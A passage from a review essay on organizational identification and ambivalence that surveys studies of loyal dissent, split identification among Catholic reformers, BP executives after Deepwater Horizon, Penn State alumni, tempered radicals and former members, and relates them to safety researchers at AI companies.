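Two other results from the larger survey qualify the idea of the loyal rebel. Normative conflict correlated with rule-breaking at 0.33 and identification at −0.10, so employees' opinions of the rules predicted rule-breaking better than their attachment to the company did. Normative conflict and identification correlated at −0.57, so people who thought badly of the rules usually identified less with the company. Some employees identify strongly and have serious objections, but they are unusual. The model's claim about conformity had less support, because strong identifiers who were content with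 the rules broke them about as often as weak identifiers did. Dahling and Gutworth point out that there was so little rule-breaking overall that a difference would have been hard to detect.

The respondents described their own jobs, which is an advantage over responding to a hypothetical scenario. But breaking a rule to help a customer is often easy to do without anyone noticing, and it is different from criticizing the company.

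Dahling and Gutworth describe work by Packer and his colleagues in which strongly identified members were more likely to dissent when they thought about goals in abstract, long-term terms than when they thought in immediate, concrete ones. Safety researchers' work involves thinking about long-term consequences, while colleagues preparing a release have a deadline to meet. This difference might lead to more dissent in safety teams even if both groups were equally attached to the company.

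### Telling loyal dissent from ambivalence

An ambivalent employee could easily be mistaken for a loyal rebel in these studies. Dahling and Gutworth looked for people who identified strongly with their organization but seriously objected to its norms, and an ambivalent employee may do both. They did not measure ambivalence, but they did measure disidentification in a separate sample of 288 employees, where it correlated with normative conflict at 0.67. The two were statistically distinct, but someone who objects to an organization's norms is fairly likely to be embarrassed by the organization as well.

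Ruth, the hypothetical researcher with mixed loyalties, scored 4 for identification with her company and 3 for disidentification. Suppose her colleague Ana scores 5 and 1, and both write memos opposing the release of a model. The memos could be identical, even though their reasons differ. Ana objects because she regards the company as hers and thinks the release will damage it. Ruth objects for the same reason, though a little less strongly, and also because she sees herself partly as an opponent of the company, which would be hard to believe if she kept quiet.

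Several later observations might separate them:

- If the company postponed the release, Ana should be satisfied. Ruth might be relieved and still look for the next thing to oppose.
- Ana should object mainly to practices that she thinks harm the company. Ruth may also object to practices that do it no harm, because they show what kind of company it is.
- When a newspaper attacks the company, Ana should feel stung. Ruth may feel stung and vindicated.
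- If the findings on citizenship and misconduct carry over, Ana should go on doing unrewarded work for the company while she argues with it. Ruth's extra effort should be less dependable.

Each of these could mislead on its own. Ana might stop helping because the argument has exhausted her. A manager who punishes the memo could also turn Ana into someone like Ruth, so researchers would have to measure both sides of her loyalty before she objected to anything.

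In *Applying the Normative Conflict Model to Organizational Deviance*, an article in a student research journal, Gutworth (2013) found that employees who saw normative conflict could respond with either constructive or destructive deviance, depending on their emotional commitment to the organization.

Asking critics whether they are loyal is not enough either, because other members of their group may disagree. Loustau and Young (*Redefining Loyalty*, 2026) studied Republicans who supported the Democrat Kamala Harris in the 2024 American presidential election. They surveyed 89 of these dissenters, 340 Republicans who supported Donald Trump and 294 Democrats six weeks before the vote, and twice more afterwards. The dissenters saw themselves as more loyal and more typical Republicans than Trump's supporters did. On a scale from −100 to 100, estimated warmth toward the dissenters was about 62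 among the dissenters, 40 among Democrats and −52 among Trump's supporters.

Members of all three groups felt warmer toward the dissenters the more loyal they believed them to be. They all valued loyalty but disagreed about who was loyal. At an AI company, a critic could sincerely believe she was defending its mission while her colleagues sincerely believed she had betrayed them. Neither belief would establish whether she also disidentified with the company. The dissenters took a real action, which is rare in this literature, although they voted in secret and risked much less than their jobs. Only 43 dissenters took part in the last round.

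### Who is allowed to criticize

Whether criticism works depends partly on who delivers it. The psychologist Matthew Hornsey and his colleagues had Australians read criticisms of Australia attributed to either an Australian or a foreigner. Readers tolerated the criticism surprisingly well when they thought it came from an Australian, but became defensive when they thought it came from a foreigner. Hornsey calls this the intergroup sensitivity effect. Liang et al. (2021) summarize later research as also showing that people are less open to criticism of their group from outsiders than from fellow members.

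Listeners' reactions seemed to depend on whether they thought the critic meant to be constructive, and they gave Australians the benefit of the doubt. Foreigners who had lived and worked in Australia for several years met just as much defensiveness as foreigners who had never been there, Hornsey told the University of Queensland (2004). This suggests that outsiders' lack of knowledge doesn't explain the reaction to them. Australian critics who lacked experience, however, could lose some of their advantage.

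Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, argue that most of the classic experiments had too few participants and relied on ratings that had no consequences. Their larger, preregistered experiment found the effect again, and it was stronger among bystanders who belonged to neither group. FORRT's replication database lists this result as a successful replication in its entry *Beyond motivated reasoning*. The effect also appeared among African American, European American and Latinx students in *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* (2023).

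People also act on their irritation at outsiders' criticism. *Motivated Collective Defensiveness*, by Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre, reports five experiments in which group members put rebutting such criticism ahead of finishing their own work, even when they had an incentive to do the work. So an AI company's staff might spend an afternoon answering an outside critic without considering whether the critic was right.

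Bystanders' reactions suggest that the effect is more than a defence of one's own side. *Rules of engagement* reports three experiments on public statements about refugees. People preferred internal to external criticism even when it counted against their own group, and they penalized fellow members who criticized others. They thought internal critics were more constructive and more expert. Journalists and the public may therefore also give more weight to a critic who belongs to the company.

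Former members are neither clearly insiders nor clearly outsiders, and no published experiment appears to have used them as the critics. A former employee has an insider's experience, but experience of Australia did not help foreigners who criticized Australians. If listeners mainly care about her motives, their reaction depends heavily on why they think she left. They might think she gave up a good job for the sake of the company's original purpose, or that she has a grudge. They might even wait until they have heard her criticism to decide whether she still counts as one of them.

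The closest experiments concern people who leave a group without criticizing it. *How Groups React to Disloyalty in the Context of Intergroup Competition* (Travaglino, Abrams and colleagues, 2014) describes judgements of former members as one of the least studied subjects in social psychology. In the first experiment, the researchers told 45 students that their taste in paintings made them either "spherical viewers" or "squared viewers". The students then watched four people solve a puzzle in a chat room. One announced he was leaving to work with the competing group, and another said he would stay.

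The students rated the person who stayed more highly, and the gap was much wider when the four belonged to the students' own group. The categories were meaningless and the students had belonged to them for only a few minutes, so people evidently need very little attachment to a group to resent someone who defects from it. Two further experiments compared people who left to join the competitor with people who left without joining it. Participants rated both less favourably than loyal members of their own group. But they judged leavers from their own group more harshly than leavers from the other group only when the leavers had joined the competitor.

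In *The Roles Of Ingroup Identification, Prior Commitment, And Group Needs*, a dissertation with three more experiments, participants who identified more strongly with the group tended to judge defectors more negatively.

These results suggest that staff who remain at an AI company would resent a colleague who moved to a rival lab more than one who went to a university, and that the staff most attached to the company would resent her most. Staff might react to a colleague who joined an organization that campaigns against the company as they would to either of these departures, depending on whether they see that organization as a competitor. The results also suggest that people inside the company might be more receptive to a researcher's criticism if she voiced it before resigning. But she could lose her job for speaking, and the listeners in these experiments had no power to dismiss anyone.

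### From a scenario to a career

Participants had nothing to lose at Duran Paints, which was an imaginary company. Their answers show what people expect an ambivalent manager to do. Those expectations may be close to the truth for long lunch breaks, since most people have taken one. But few people have publicly accused an employer of endangering the world, so they have little experience from which to predict whether they would.

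It is also hard to predict how real consequences for dissenters would change the results. They might strengthen the pattern in Packer's model, because only someone who cares a great deal about a company would risk her career to improve it. Or they might reverse it, because the person who identifies most with the company also loses most if her colleagues reject her. A researcher with savings and offers from other labs may find it easier to speak than a more devoted colleague without them. Experiments in which dissenters risk almost nothing cannot settle this, especially when the participants are students, who usually haven't worked for long and rarely support a family.

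Packer's distinction between dissent and disengagement is also hard to apply to an employee who resigns and publishes her reasons. Students who dislike the drinking culture can complain or keep their distance, and it is easy to tell which they have done. The employee both distances herself from the company, as a weakly identified member would, and tries to change its norms, as a strongly identified one would. The experiments offer no basis for classifying her.

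A better study would follow people through a real decision. Gomila and Paluck did this on a small scale in *The Social and Psychological Characteristics of Norm Deviants*, at Princeton University, where most students were expected to join an "eating club" at the end of their second year. They interviewed older students who had broken with the custom, then surveyed younger ones during the semester when they had to choose. An equivalent study at AI companies would measure safety researchers' identification and disidentification when they were hired and every few months afterward, and record who later objected, left or did both. Because public dissent is rare, several companies would have to take part for years, and each would have to let outsiders ask its staff how they felt about their employer.

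## Field studies of members at odds with their leaders

Field studies lack the controls of an experiment, but the people in them have something real to lose. Management researchers have studied Catholics who campaigned to reform their Church, oil executives after a disaster, staff at a socially responsible retailer and people who sell for Amway. Most of this work is qualitative. The researchers observe or interview people, then build an explanation from what they find. These methods are good for learning how mixed loyalties develop and what people do about them, but they can't establish how common mixed loyalties are.

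### Catholics who tried to change the Church

In January 2002, a small group of Catholics met after Mass in a parish basement in Wellesley, Massachusetts, to mourn and respond to the child sexual abuse scandal in the Archdiocese of Boston. They founded Voice of the Faithful, which grew into a national movement. Bruce, in *Faithful Revolution*, describes its aims as supporting victims, supporting priests who had not abused anyone, and changing the structure of the Church so abuse would stop.

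In *The Faithful Rise Up*, Gutierrez, Howard-Grenville and Scully (2010) studied how committed Catholics became activists. Their central idea is split identification, in which a member still identifies with the normative aspects of an institution, roughly its values and ideals, but disidentifies with its organizational aspects, roughly the way people run it. A Catholic might still define herself by the Gospel, the Mass and her parish while defining herself against a hierarchy that had protected abusers.

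Their model has three steps:

1. Members split their identification.
2. They try to repair the split by seeking change.
3. They respond when other people challenge their claim to belong.

Gutierrez and colleagues write of members "crafting" the split, which implies that it takes some work. Voice of the Faithful, for example, distinguished in its aims between priests who had abused children and those who had not, so a member could attack the Church's handling of abuse without turning against her own pastor. Its motto, "Keep the Faith, Change the Church", makes explicit the larger division between the faith and the Church.

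Splitting may also make the conflict easier to bear. Suppose that Maria, a parishioner, answers the same questions as Ruth, the safety researcher with mixed loyalties. Maria scores 3 for identification and 3 for disidentification when asked about "the Church", and the ambivalence formula gives her a 3. When asked about the Church's ideals and its government separately, she scores 5 and 1 for the ideals and 1 and 5 for the government. Both pairs give −1, the lowest possible ambivalence. She has replaced one conflicted attitude with two that she can hold wholeheartedly. She still counts as ambivalent under the stricter definition, because both targets are aspects of the same Church. This reading goes beyond what Gutierrez and colleagues claim, but researchers could test it by asking activists both kinds of question.

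The second step explains why such people campaign rather than grumble or drift away. Maria opposes the organization that embodies her ideals. She can resolve this conflict by changing the organization, which is what activism attempts, or by giving up the ideals. Because she distinguishes between the two, she can also see what to change and what to leave alone. Voice of the Faithful's *10th Year Conference* (2012) programme describes a movement for "governance reform", whose mission is to help the faithful take an active part in governing and guiding the Church.

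Packer's loyal dissenters also wanted to improve their groups, but in his model they didn't have to define themselves against any part of the group. Gutierrez and colleagues describe people who want to improve their group and also define themselves against part of it. If their activism is an attempt to repair the group, real reform should satisfy them, as it should satisfy loyal dissenters.

The third step begins when others deny that a critic can be a true member. A speaker at a Voice of the Faithful gathering acknowledged that members had faced criticism and distrust from fellow Catholics. Many had also struggled with their own reluctance, telling the speaker that they weren't joiners or rabble-rousers and had been happier sitting quietly in church. The speaker called the project "fundamentally risky" because members were trying to change something they cherished, which was part of who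 they were.

Maria's argument depends on her being Catholic, so she can't agree if bishops tell her she isn't. An outsider who attacks the Church doesn't face this risk. Bruce describes the movement as a struggle to challenge Church leaders while winning acceptance as legitimately Catholic. One way to defend a claim to be Catholic is to use the Church's own language. The 2012 programme opens with a quotation from Pope John XXIII, and the mission statement promises a "prayerful voice, attentive to the Spirit". A review of *Voices of the Faithful* (2010) gives the subtitle of D'Antonio and Pogorelc's book about the group as "Loyal Catholics Striving for Change". Members could also have made smaller demands, or stopped insisting that they belonged. The Republicans who voted for Kamala Harris faced a similar dispute over who was loyal, but they could settle it privately in a polling booth.

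Splits between members and leaders can evidently last. Voice of the Faithful still held conferences after ten years and marked its twentieth anniversary under the title "20 Years Keeping the Faith, Changing the Church". The split was therefore not fully repaired after two decades, though the membership may have changed considerably in that time.

However, Gutierrez and colleagues explain only how people who became activists got there, which creates a selection problem. Other Catholics may have split their identification in the same way and stayed quiet, and others may have stopped identifying with the ideals as well as the organization. Researchers would need to follow all these groups to learn how often a split leads to activism.

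*Leaving the Catholic Church* (Pummerer, Reinhardt and Nielsen, 2025) offers a little evidence about who stays. It reports surveys of 583 people questioned once and 271 questioned repeatedly about their intentions to leave. Low levels of three aspects of identification predicted wanting to leave: solidarity with other members, satisfaction with belonging, and centrality, which is how important membership is to a person's sense of self. A split identifier would presumably keep her solidarity and centrality but lose some satisfaction, so she should be less inclined to leave than someone who had lost all three.

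The researchers also asked whether these links depended on whether members accepted the Church's authority, whether they believed it could change, or its reputation in society. The one-off survey gave evidence that they did, but the repeated measurements reported in *Leaving the Catholic Church* did not confirm it. This leaves it uncertain whether hope of change keeps critics inside, which matters for the idea of repair. The same paper cites a Pew Research Center finding that 48% of American Catholics who left gave religious beliefs and morals as their main reason. People who have stopped believing in the ideals can no longer have a split identification.

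Unlike lay Catholics, ministers depend on their church for a salary. *Sober Intoxication* summarizes a study by Creed, DeJordy and Lok (2010) of ministers in two Protestant denominations who saw a contradiction between the inclusiveness of the Gospel and their churches' marginalization of LGBT people. This experience moved them to try to modernize the churches from within. Their position is closer to a lab researcher's than a lay Catholic's is, since they were criticizing the institution in which they had made their careers. They could also present reform as obedience to the institution's own central text, because they took their standard from it.

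### BP executives after the Gulf oil spill

On April 20, 2010, BP's Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded off the coast of Louisiana, killing 11 men and injuring 17 others. It sank two days later and caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history. In August, the National Communication Association (2010) reported that BP had put $20 billion in escrow as an initial payment for the damage.

Petriglieri (2015), in *Co-creating Relationship Repair*, studied BP executives during and after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The spill destabilized their identification, meaning that they began to doubt whether their own identity still matched BP's. They felt ambivalent towards both the company and their own part in it. After reassessing the relationship, some reidentified with BP, while others deidentified, or cut the tie. Unlike disidentification, deidentification can end in indifference to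 BP.

Executives had seen in BP two qualities they valued in themselves, technical excellence and environmental consciousness, and the spill threatened both. Petriglieri found that executives fully resolved their ambivalence and strongly reidentified only when the company gave them official opportunities to exercise those qualities by working on its response. An engineer who helped design a way to close the well, for example, would have been doing excellent technical work for BP when the public doubted that BP could do any. Petriglieri calls this co-created repair, because the organization has to offer the opportunity and the member has to take it.

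Executives without such opportunities relied on social information, meaning what other people conveyed to them about BP and their place in it. Some of this information supported their identification with BP and some undermined it. Petriglieri treats it as key to how they resolved their doubts, but it did not produce reidentification as strong as working on the response did.

Ashforth and colleagues argued in their earlier review of identification that people can act their way into identification as well as think or feel their way into it. This may explain why work did what reassurance could not. An executive who spends months cleaning up after her employer has new evidence of what BP people do, including her own work.

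Selection may also explain this result, because BP presumably did not hand out these assignments at random. Managers may have chosen people they trusted, and loyal executives may have volunteered. If so, some of those who worked on the response would have reidentified anyway. Interviews cannot fully rule this out, because an executive who has made her peace with the company may also remember her doubts as milder, or her work as more important, than they were. The finding that work was necessary for strong reidentification covers only executives at one company after one disaster, and it would be useful to know what happened to people who asked to help and were turned down.

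The BP study nevertheless shows how an organization can affect whether members repair their relationship with it, which the Catholic case does not. Gutierrez and colleagues describe members who tried to repair the relationship by pressing for change. At BP, the organization itself could help or prevent the repair, though reassuring messages from the chief executive would not have been enough.

### How organizations produce mixed loyalties

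Executives at BP became ambivalent after a shock, but ordinary work in an organization can also produce ambivalence. Ashforth, Rogers and colleagues (2014), in *Ambivalence in Organizations*, trace it to oppositions, in which people face opposing demands. They group the sources into conflicting identities, goals and roles; dualities and paradoxes; objects with several sides; and factors involving time. In one of their examples, a symphony orchestra expressed two identities during a musicians' strike, one about artistic excellence and the other about money.

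Conflicting values affect members differently, however. The management scholar Marya Besharov (2014) studied a retail company that pursued social goals as well as profit. Staff disagreed about how much each goal should count, yet the same differences of values led some to identify with the company and others to disidentify. She traced the outcome to how members dealt with one another, including how managers handled the differences, rather than to the values alone. Knowing that a company has a social mission and a sales target is therefore not enough to predict whether an employee will identify with it. If a shop stocks a popular but less ethical product to stay open, one employee may see good judgement where a colleague sees betrayal.

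Some organizations deliberately work on their members' identities. Amway sells products such as nutritional supplements and cosmetics through self-employed distributors. It cannot give them orders as an employer would, so it depends heavily on getting them to see themselves as Amway people. Pratt (2000), in *The good, the bad, and the ambivalent*, carried out an ethnographic study of these distributors, which means studying a group closely in its own setting. He divided the company's methods into two kinds:

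- Sensebreaking breaks down the meaning that a person gives to her life. A recruit might come to feel, for example, that her present job will never give her family what they need.
- Sensegiving supplies a new meaning. She might learn to see herself as an independent business owner who is building something for her children.

If both succeed, the distributor identifies with Amway. If either fails, she may deidentify, disidentify or become ambivalent. In this account, mixed loyalty can result from a partly successful attempt to create loyalty, even if the organization has not betrayed her or changed.

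Something similar could happen at an AI company. A recruit from the AI safety community may believe that building more powerful systems is wrong. The company would have to weaken that belief, perhaps by arguing that somebody will build them anyway, and then persuade her that working there is responsible. If she accepted the first argument but only half believed the second, she would be left certain of neither her old view nor the company's. No study shows that this happens, and AI companies have much less need than Amway to rely on identity, since they can pay salaries and give instructions.

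Ambivalence can also serve an organization. In *Transforming work-family conflict into commitment in network marketing organizations*, Pratt and Rosa (2003) found that three such firms turned members' conflict between work and family into commitment by making fellow workers into a kind of family and by bringing relatives into the business. So an employee who feels torn is not necessarily about to resign, and her employer may have found a way to use the tension.

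### Four ways of responding

Ashforth, Rogers and colleagues distinguish four main responses to strong ambivalence. The examples in the table are invented and concern an executive who is both proud and ashamed of BP after the spill.

| Response | What a person does | How the executive might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Keeps the conflict out of mind | Buries herself in her own department and stops reading about the spill |
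| Domination | Strengthens one side until it overwhelms the other | Decides that BP was always reckless, or that its critics are all ignorant |
| Compromise | Gives each side part of what it wants | Stays at BP but moves to a job that has nothing to do with drilling |
| Holism | Accepts both sides fully | Admits that she is proud of the engineers and ashamed of the spill, and keeps both in view when she makes decisions |

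Split identification is hard to place in this scheme. Maria gives full weight to both her faith and her opposition, as in holism, but she does so by directing them at different things. Whether she has accepted the tension or found a way not to feel it would depend on how she thinks about the Church as a whole. Ashforth, Rogers and colleagues also allow for people who are not conscious of their ambivalence, whom a questionnaire would not detect.

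They also argue that no response is best in every situation, and they judge each one by how much it reduces the intensity of the ambivalence, whether by addressing its source or its symptoms. This measure is reasonable for a psychologist but strange for a safety researcher. If she talked herself out of a justified worry about a model, she would feel less torn, and the response would count as effective to that extent. If she kept worrying and raising the matter, her response might count as ineffective even if she turned out to be right.

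*When Positives and Negatives Collide* (2022) tested the scheme with a new questionnaire for employees, whose answers separated into the same four responses. Holism and compromise reduced the harm that ambivalence towards the organization did to employees' ordinary work and innovation, but avoidance and domination did not. Employees were especially likely to use holism and compromise if they had a proactive personality or a job that encouraged initiative. Research jobs often encourage initiative, so ambivalent researchers may be more likely to respond in these two ways.

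However, that study also measures outcomes that matter to the employer. An employee can perform well while staying silent, and domination may have benefits that performance measures miss. For example, a person about to denounce her company in public probably has to let one side of her feelings win, at least for a while. Ashforth, Rogers and colleagues note that reactions to ambivalence range from paralysis to going back and forth to strong, concerted action.

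The theory also applies to groups. Members of a team can feel that "we" are both drawn to something and repelled by it, and this ambivalence can spread from individuals to the team or from the team to individuals. If a few members of a close safety team came to doubt the company, their colleagues' doubts might not be independent evidence about it. A team that talked openly about its mixed feelings might also find them easier to live with than each member would alone.

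### Tempered radicals

Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully (1995) used the term "tempered radicals" for people committed both to their organization and to a cause, community or ideology at odds with its dominant culture. They want to succeed at work and also to change their workplace. Scully later joined Gutierrez and Howard-Grenville in the study of Catholics, and the two ideas are related. But while a split identifier defines herself against part of the institution, a tempered radical has two conflicting commitments and need not disidentify with anything.

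Of the types in these studies, the tempered radical looks most like a researcher who belongs to the AI safety community and also cares about her company. The researcher's situation could be an ordinary conflict between two identities. The resemblance is imperfect, however, because many AI companies officially share the safety community's cause. A tempered radical in an ordinary firm knows that her values are unwelcome there, or at least unusual, while a safety researcher may hear the chief executive profess her values in speeches and disagree with him only about what they require.

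Meyerson and Scully list co-optation, in which the organization gradually absorbs the radical, among the drawbacks of living this way. She learns its language so that managers will listen to her, accepts small concessions, gains seniority and has more to lose each year. Eventually she may defend decisions she joined to prevent. Co-optation is hard to detect because it looks much the same to others, and often to the person herself, as changing her mind for good reasons. The network marketing firms that converted ambivalence into commitment show that an organization can overcome a member's doubts without answering them.

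Tempered radicals also face suspicion from both sides. Colleagues may think that a tempered radical is not really one of them, while people committed to the cause wonder whether she has sold out. Her conduct can strengthen both suspicions. If she argues against a plan on Monday and helps to carry it out on Tuesday, people may call her a hypocrite. Ashforth, Rogers and colleagues define hypocrisy as an inconsistency between words and deeds and point out that it can result from ambivalence, so she may have been sincere on both days.

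Suspicion from both sides could also change a tempered radical's loyalties. The experiments on criticism showed that listeners give fellow members more benefit of the doubt than they give outsiders. A tempered radical whom neither side regards as a member would lose that advantage with both. She might then drop one commitment just to belong somewhere, and her choice would not show which side had the better case.

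### Testing the comparison with AI labs

A Catholic who believes that the Catholic sacraments are the real ones can't get them from another church, but splitting her identification lets her keep them. A safety researcher who falls out with her company's leaders has less reason to split, because she can often take her ideals to similar work at a competitor, a university or a nonprofit. Researchers who stay despite such a conflict are therefore a selected group. A researcher's position is closer to the Catholic's if she thinks that only a few companies matter and that they all behave alike.

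The cases also differ in who owns the ideals. Catholic teaching is far older than any living bishop, so Maria can accuse the bishops of betraying something that does not belong to them. An AI company's leaders may have written its founding principles and may be able to rewrite them, so a researcher who appeals to those principles can find that they have changed. If she appeals instead to the standards of the AI safety community, she relies on an independent authority outside the company, which makes her closer to a tempered radical than to a split identifier. The ministers are a better model for a researcher who holds her company to a written promise, as long as the promise stays in force.

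Voice of the Faithful also formed in response to harms that had already happened. People could dispute who was to blame and what to do, but not whether abusing children was wrong. Disputes at AI companies often concern harms that may never occur, and a colleague who supports a release may simply think the danger is smaller. Splitting requires a researcher to say which part of the company has gone wrong, which is harder when the disagreement is about probabilities.

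These differences make it uncertain whether such a split would lead lab staff to activism, but two parts of Gutierrez and colleagues' account still largely hold. Committed members can oppose how an institution is run without giving up its ideals, and one well-described case is enough to show that this is possible. Critics who claim to speak for an institution's true purpose should also expect others to dispute their membership, a point the survey of Republican dissenters supports too. If anything, a company can press this challenge harder than a parish can, because a manager can fire an employee.

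BP's executives were employees, as safety researchers are, but they had not joined the company to prevent oil spills. Environmental consciousness was part of how they saw themselves, and the response to the spill gave them an unusual chance to act on it. Preventing harm is a safety researcher's normal job. If working on safety were enough to restore identification, safety researchers should be among the most contented people at an AI company. The work probably also has to have an effect. An executive who helped to stop the leak could see that it had stopped. A researcher whose findings delay a release has similar evidence that the company is what she hoped it was. If nobody uses her findings, she may take the work itself as proof that the company is not what she hoped.

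The spill was also an accident, and BP's leaders wanted it to end as much as anyone did. A researcher may object to something her leaders chose and would choose again, such as releasing a model early. Putting her in charge of dealing with the consequences would let her use her skills but would not change the decision. The BP finding should therefore transfer best to accidents and security failures, where staff and leaders want the same outcome. After a deliberate decision or a broken promise, repair would have to include some power over the next decision, which Petriglieri's executives were more likely to have than most researchers are.

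## Studies of people who have left

The Catholic reformers stayed in their Church, and some of BP's executives came to identify with the company again. People who leave an organization can still define themselves by it. Ashforth and colleagues open their review with a passage by someone who had loved a job and thought the time was right to leave. A couple of months after changing jobs, the writer felt a sense of loss and wondered, "Had I become what I was doing?" The old organization may matter even more to someone who leaves in anger, because she has to explain why she belonged to something she now condemns.

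Researchers have studied what happens to former nuns, university graduates, ex-members of religious movements and whistleblowers. None of the studies described here covers AI companies.

### Becoming an ex

The best-known account of role exit, the process of leaving a role that was central to one's identity and building a new identity as a former holder of it, is *Becoming an Ex* (1988) by the sociologist Helen Rose Fuchs Ebaugh. She interviewed 185 people, including former doctors, police officers, convicts and alcoholics, as well as divorced people and mothers without custody of their children. She had been a nun herself. Her interviewees tended to describe four stages, which the invented case of a nun can illustrate:

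1. First doubts. The nun begins to question a role she had taken for granted. Her order relaxes its rules, for example, and she finds she no longer knows what the rules were for.
2. Seeking alternatives. She compares her life with others she could lead and perhaps tries one out, by taking a university course and making friends there.
3. The turning point. An event, sometimes a trivial one, turns long deliberation into a decision. It also gives her a reason for leaving that other people can understand.
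4. Creating the ex-role. She builds a life as a former nun, which differs from the life of a woman who never entered a convent. People ask why she left, and she may still take criticism of nuns personally.

Ebaugh called what remains of the old role a "hangover identity". She also found that other people influence the process of leaving from the beginning. A nun's doubts are likely to grow if she mentions them to a friend who shares them, while a friend who disagrees may persuade her to think again.

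During the second stage, people often adopt the values of a group they hope to join, which makes the later move easier. A safety researcher who belongs to the AI safety community may already have those values when she begins to doubt her company. She would have less to build after leaving than the nun does, which might make leaving easier.

Ebaugh studied mainly people who chose to leave a role. *Role exit from home to homeless*, by Breese and Feltey, reordered her stages to describe women in shelters and transitional housing, who had not left their homes voluntarily. A dismissed employee may also go through the stages in a different order. The dismissal is her turning point, and she might only then look for earlier doubts that make sense of it.

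A more basic limitation of the interviews is that they included only people who had left. Many people doubt their jobs and look at advertisements for others, but stay for decades. Ebaugh's stages describe how people who left remember leaving, so they cannot predict whether an employee with doubts will resign.

### Penn State alumni after a scandal

In November 2011, prosecutors accused Jerry Sandusky, a retired assistant football coach at Penn State, of sexually abusing children, sometimes on campus. Within a week, the Board of Trustees removed the university's president and its revered head coach, Joe Paterno, who had reported an allegation to his superiors but not to the police. A court later convicted Sandusky.

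For *The Past Is Not Dead* (2018), Eury, Kreiner and colleagues obtained 25,335 messages that 14,309 alumni sent to the university over the following year. They coded about 1,500 in detail, adding messages in batches until new ones no longer changed their categories. Many alumni wrote about who they had been as students, how they felt now and what they would do in future, often in the same message.

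The researchers introduced the term legacy identification for the part of a person's self-concept that remains from past experience with an organization. It can lie dormant for years and become important again when something threatens the organization's reputation. They argue that current members can have it too, for instance when an employee still identifies with the company as it was under its previous leaders. A safety researcher could likewise remain attached to her company as it was when she joined, while feeling little attachment to it as it is now.

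Alumni responded to the scandal in five ways:

| Response | What the person does | Example from the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional identification | Remains attached without reservation | Promises to support Penn State forever |
| Disidentification | Breaks with the university | Will no longer encourage a teenage son to apply |
| Reconciled identification | Admits to anger or shame but decides to remain attached | Will still give, because the university is bigger than one person |
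| Selective identification | Embraces some parts and rejects others | Stops funding the university but still supports a student charity for sick children |
| Conditional identification | Makes future attachment depend on changes | Will give nothing until the president and the trustees have gone |

Eury and colleagues treat the last three as new forms of ambivalent identification and report that most of their material fell into them. But not all three meet the stricter definition. Reconciled alumni seem to have overcome their ambivalence, and a conditional donor may just be bargaining. Selective identification fits best, if the writer defined himself against the trustees and was not merely angry with them. Some of the evidence for disidentification is also doubtful, because it includes expressions of embarrassment at having studied at the university.

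The researchers distinguish selective identification from the split identification of Catholic reformers. The reformers split their loyalties as a group and hoped to repair the Church, whereas an individual graduate could permanently identify with the parts of Penn State she liked and disown the rest.

Many alumni protected their attachment to the university by directing most of their anger elsewhere, especially at the trustees, but also at the media and the college sports authority that punished the football team. They disagreed about what the leaders had done wrong. One refused to donate while Paterno kept his job, and another wanted nothing to do with Penn State until everyone responsible for Paterno's treatment had gone. We therefore cannot infer what someone wants an organization's leaders to do from the fact that she disidentifies with them.

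Penn State had more than 673,000 alumni, and about 2% of them wrote. Graduates who felt neutral had little reason to write, and neutral identification does not appear among the five responses. The messages can't show how common each response was among all alumni. They also record intentions, such as a threat to stop donating, rather than what people later did.

Some of the anger lasted even after the university replaced its president and many of its trustees, as alumni had demanded. Athletic Business's *Penn State Still Grappling with Sandusky Fallout* describes a board meeting six years after the scandal at which a trustee elected by alumni attacked the leadership for distancing the university from Paterno. Some other alumni trustees nodded, and several of the remaining trustees walked out.

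### Defectors, whistleblowers and apostates

Penn State alumni had graduated long before they had anything to protest. When people leave in protest, what happens to them afterward depends partly on who wants to hear their story. The sociologist David Bromley (1998) distinguished three roles for people who leave an organization in contested circumstances. *Defectors, Ordinary Leavetakers and Apostates* (Introvigne, 1999) quotes his definitions of the defector and the apostate.

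| Role | Who shapes the account with the leaver | Where the account puts the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Defector | The organization's authorities, who permit and manage the exit | Mainly on the leaver, who could not meet its standards |
| Whistleblower | An outside regulator, which uses the testimony to impose sanctions | On particular practices, which the leaver opposed out of conscience |
| Apostate | A coalition of the organization's opponents | On the organization as a whole, which captured her and from which she escaped |

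Bromley linked the three roles to how much society trusts the organization. A respected organization, which he called allegiant, can usually settle a departure privately. A priest who leaves the Catholic priesthood, for example, often accepts that he fell short of the Church's standards. A contestant organization, such as an ordinary business, has some legitimacy, but outsiders expect to supervise it and will listen to specific complaints. A subversive organization is one that many people already consider a threat, so a leaver who condemns all of it will find allies.

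The same grievance can therefore lead to different roles. An accountant who discovers false invoices in a monastery might leave quietly with the abbot's blessing. In a company, she might take the invoices to a regulator. In a movement that campaigners called a cult, the campaigners might help her tell a larger story, in which the invoices showed what the movement had always been. A regulator could see an AI company as contestant, while someone who thinks it endangers humanity could see it as subversive, so the company's critics could take either of the last two roles.

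Bromley used "apostate" for a social position, though the word sounds like an insult. According to Momen, scholars in the 1980s applied it to people who left a religion, especially the one they were born into, and by the late 1990s had narrowed it to those who left in a dispute and joined an opposing group. The philosopher Max Scheler had earlier given the word a psychological meaning. *The History of Credibility Attacks Against Former Cult Members* (Kent and Swanson, 2017) reproduces a passage in which he describes an apostate as someone who holds a new belief mainly to fight the old one and is still bound by his past.

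Scheler's apostate clearly disidentifies with the group he left, but Bromley's might not, because Bromley defines apostates by their role. A former employee who worked for a campaign against her old company because she thought its products were dangerous would have that role, even if she rarely thought of herself as an ex-employee. One who spent every evening hating the company but found no one to publish his views would have only the psychology Scheler describes.

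Apostates attract attention but may be uncommon. Introvigne studied former members of New Acropolis, an esoteric movement in France that critics called both a cult and an extreme right-wing group. The movement gave him its membership records, which listed 530 people who had stopped paying their fees since 1986. About 294 of them received his questionnaire and 120 replied. He classified people as apostates if they called New Acropolis a dangerous cult, accused it of spreading false ideas, or said it used brainwashing or fraud, and as defectors if they regretted leaving and did not feel that it had put excessive pressure on them. The rest were ordinary leavetakers, a category he added for people whose departure nobody contested. In Bitter Winter's *Are Second-Generation Apostates from the Unification Church Reliable*, he reports 11.7% apostates, 16.7% defectors and 71.6% ordinary leavetakers.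 When asked for their main reason for leaving, 65% said the experience had been interesting but had lasted long enough.

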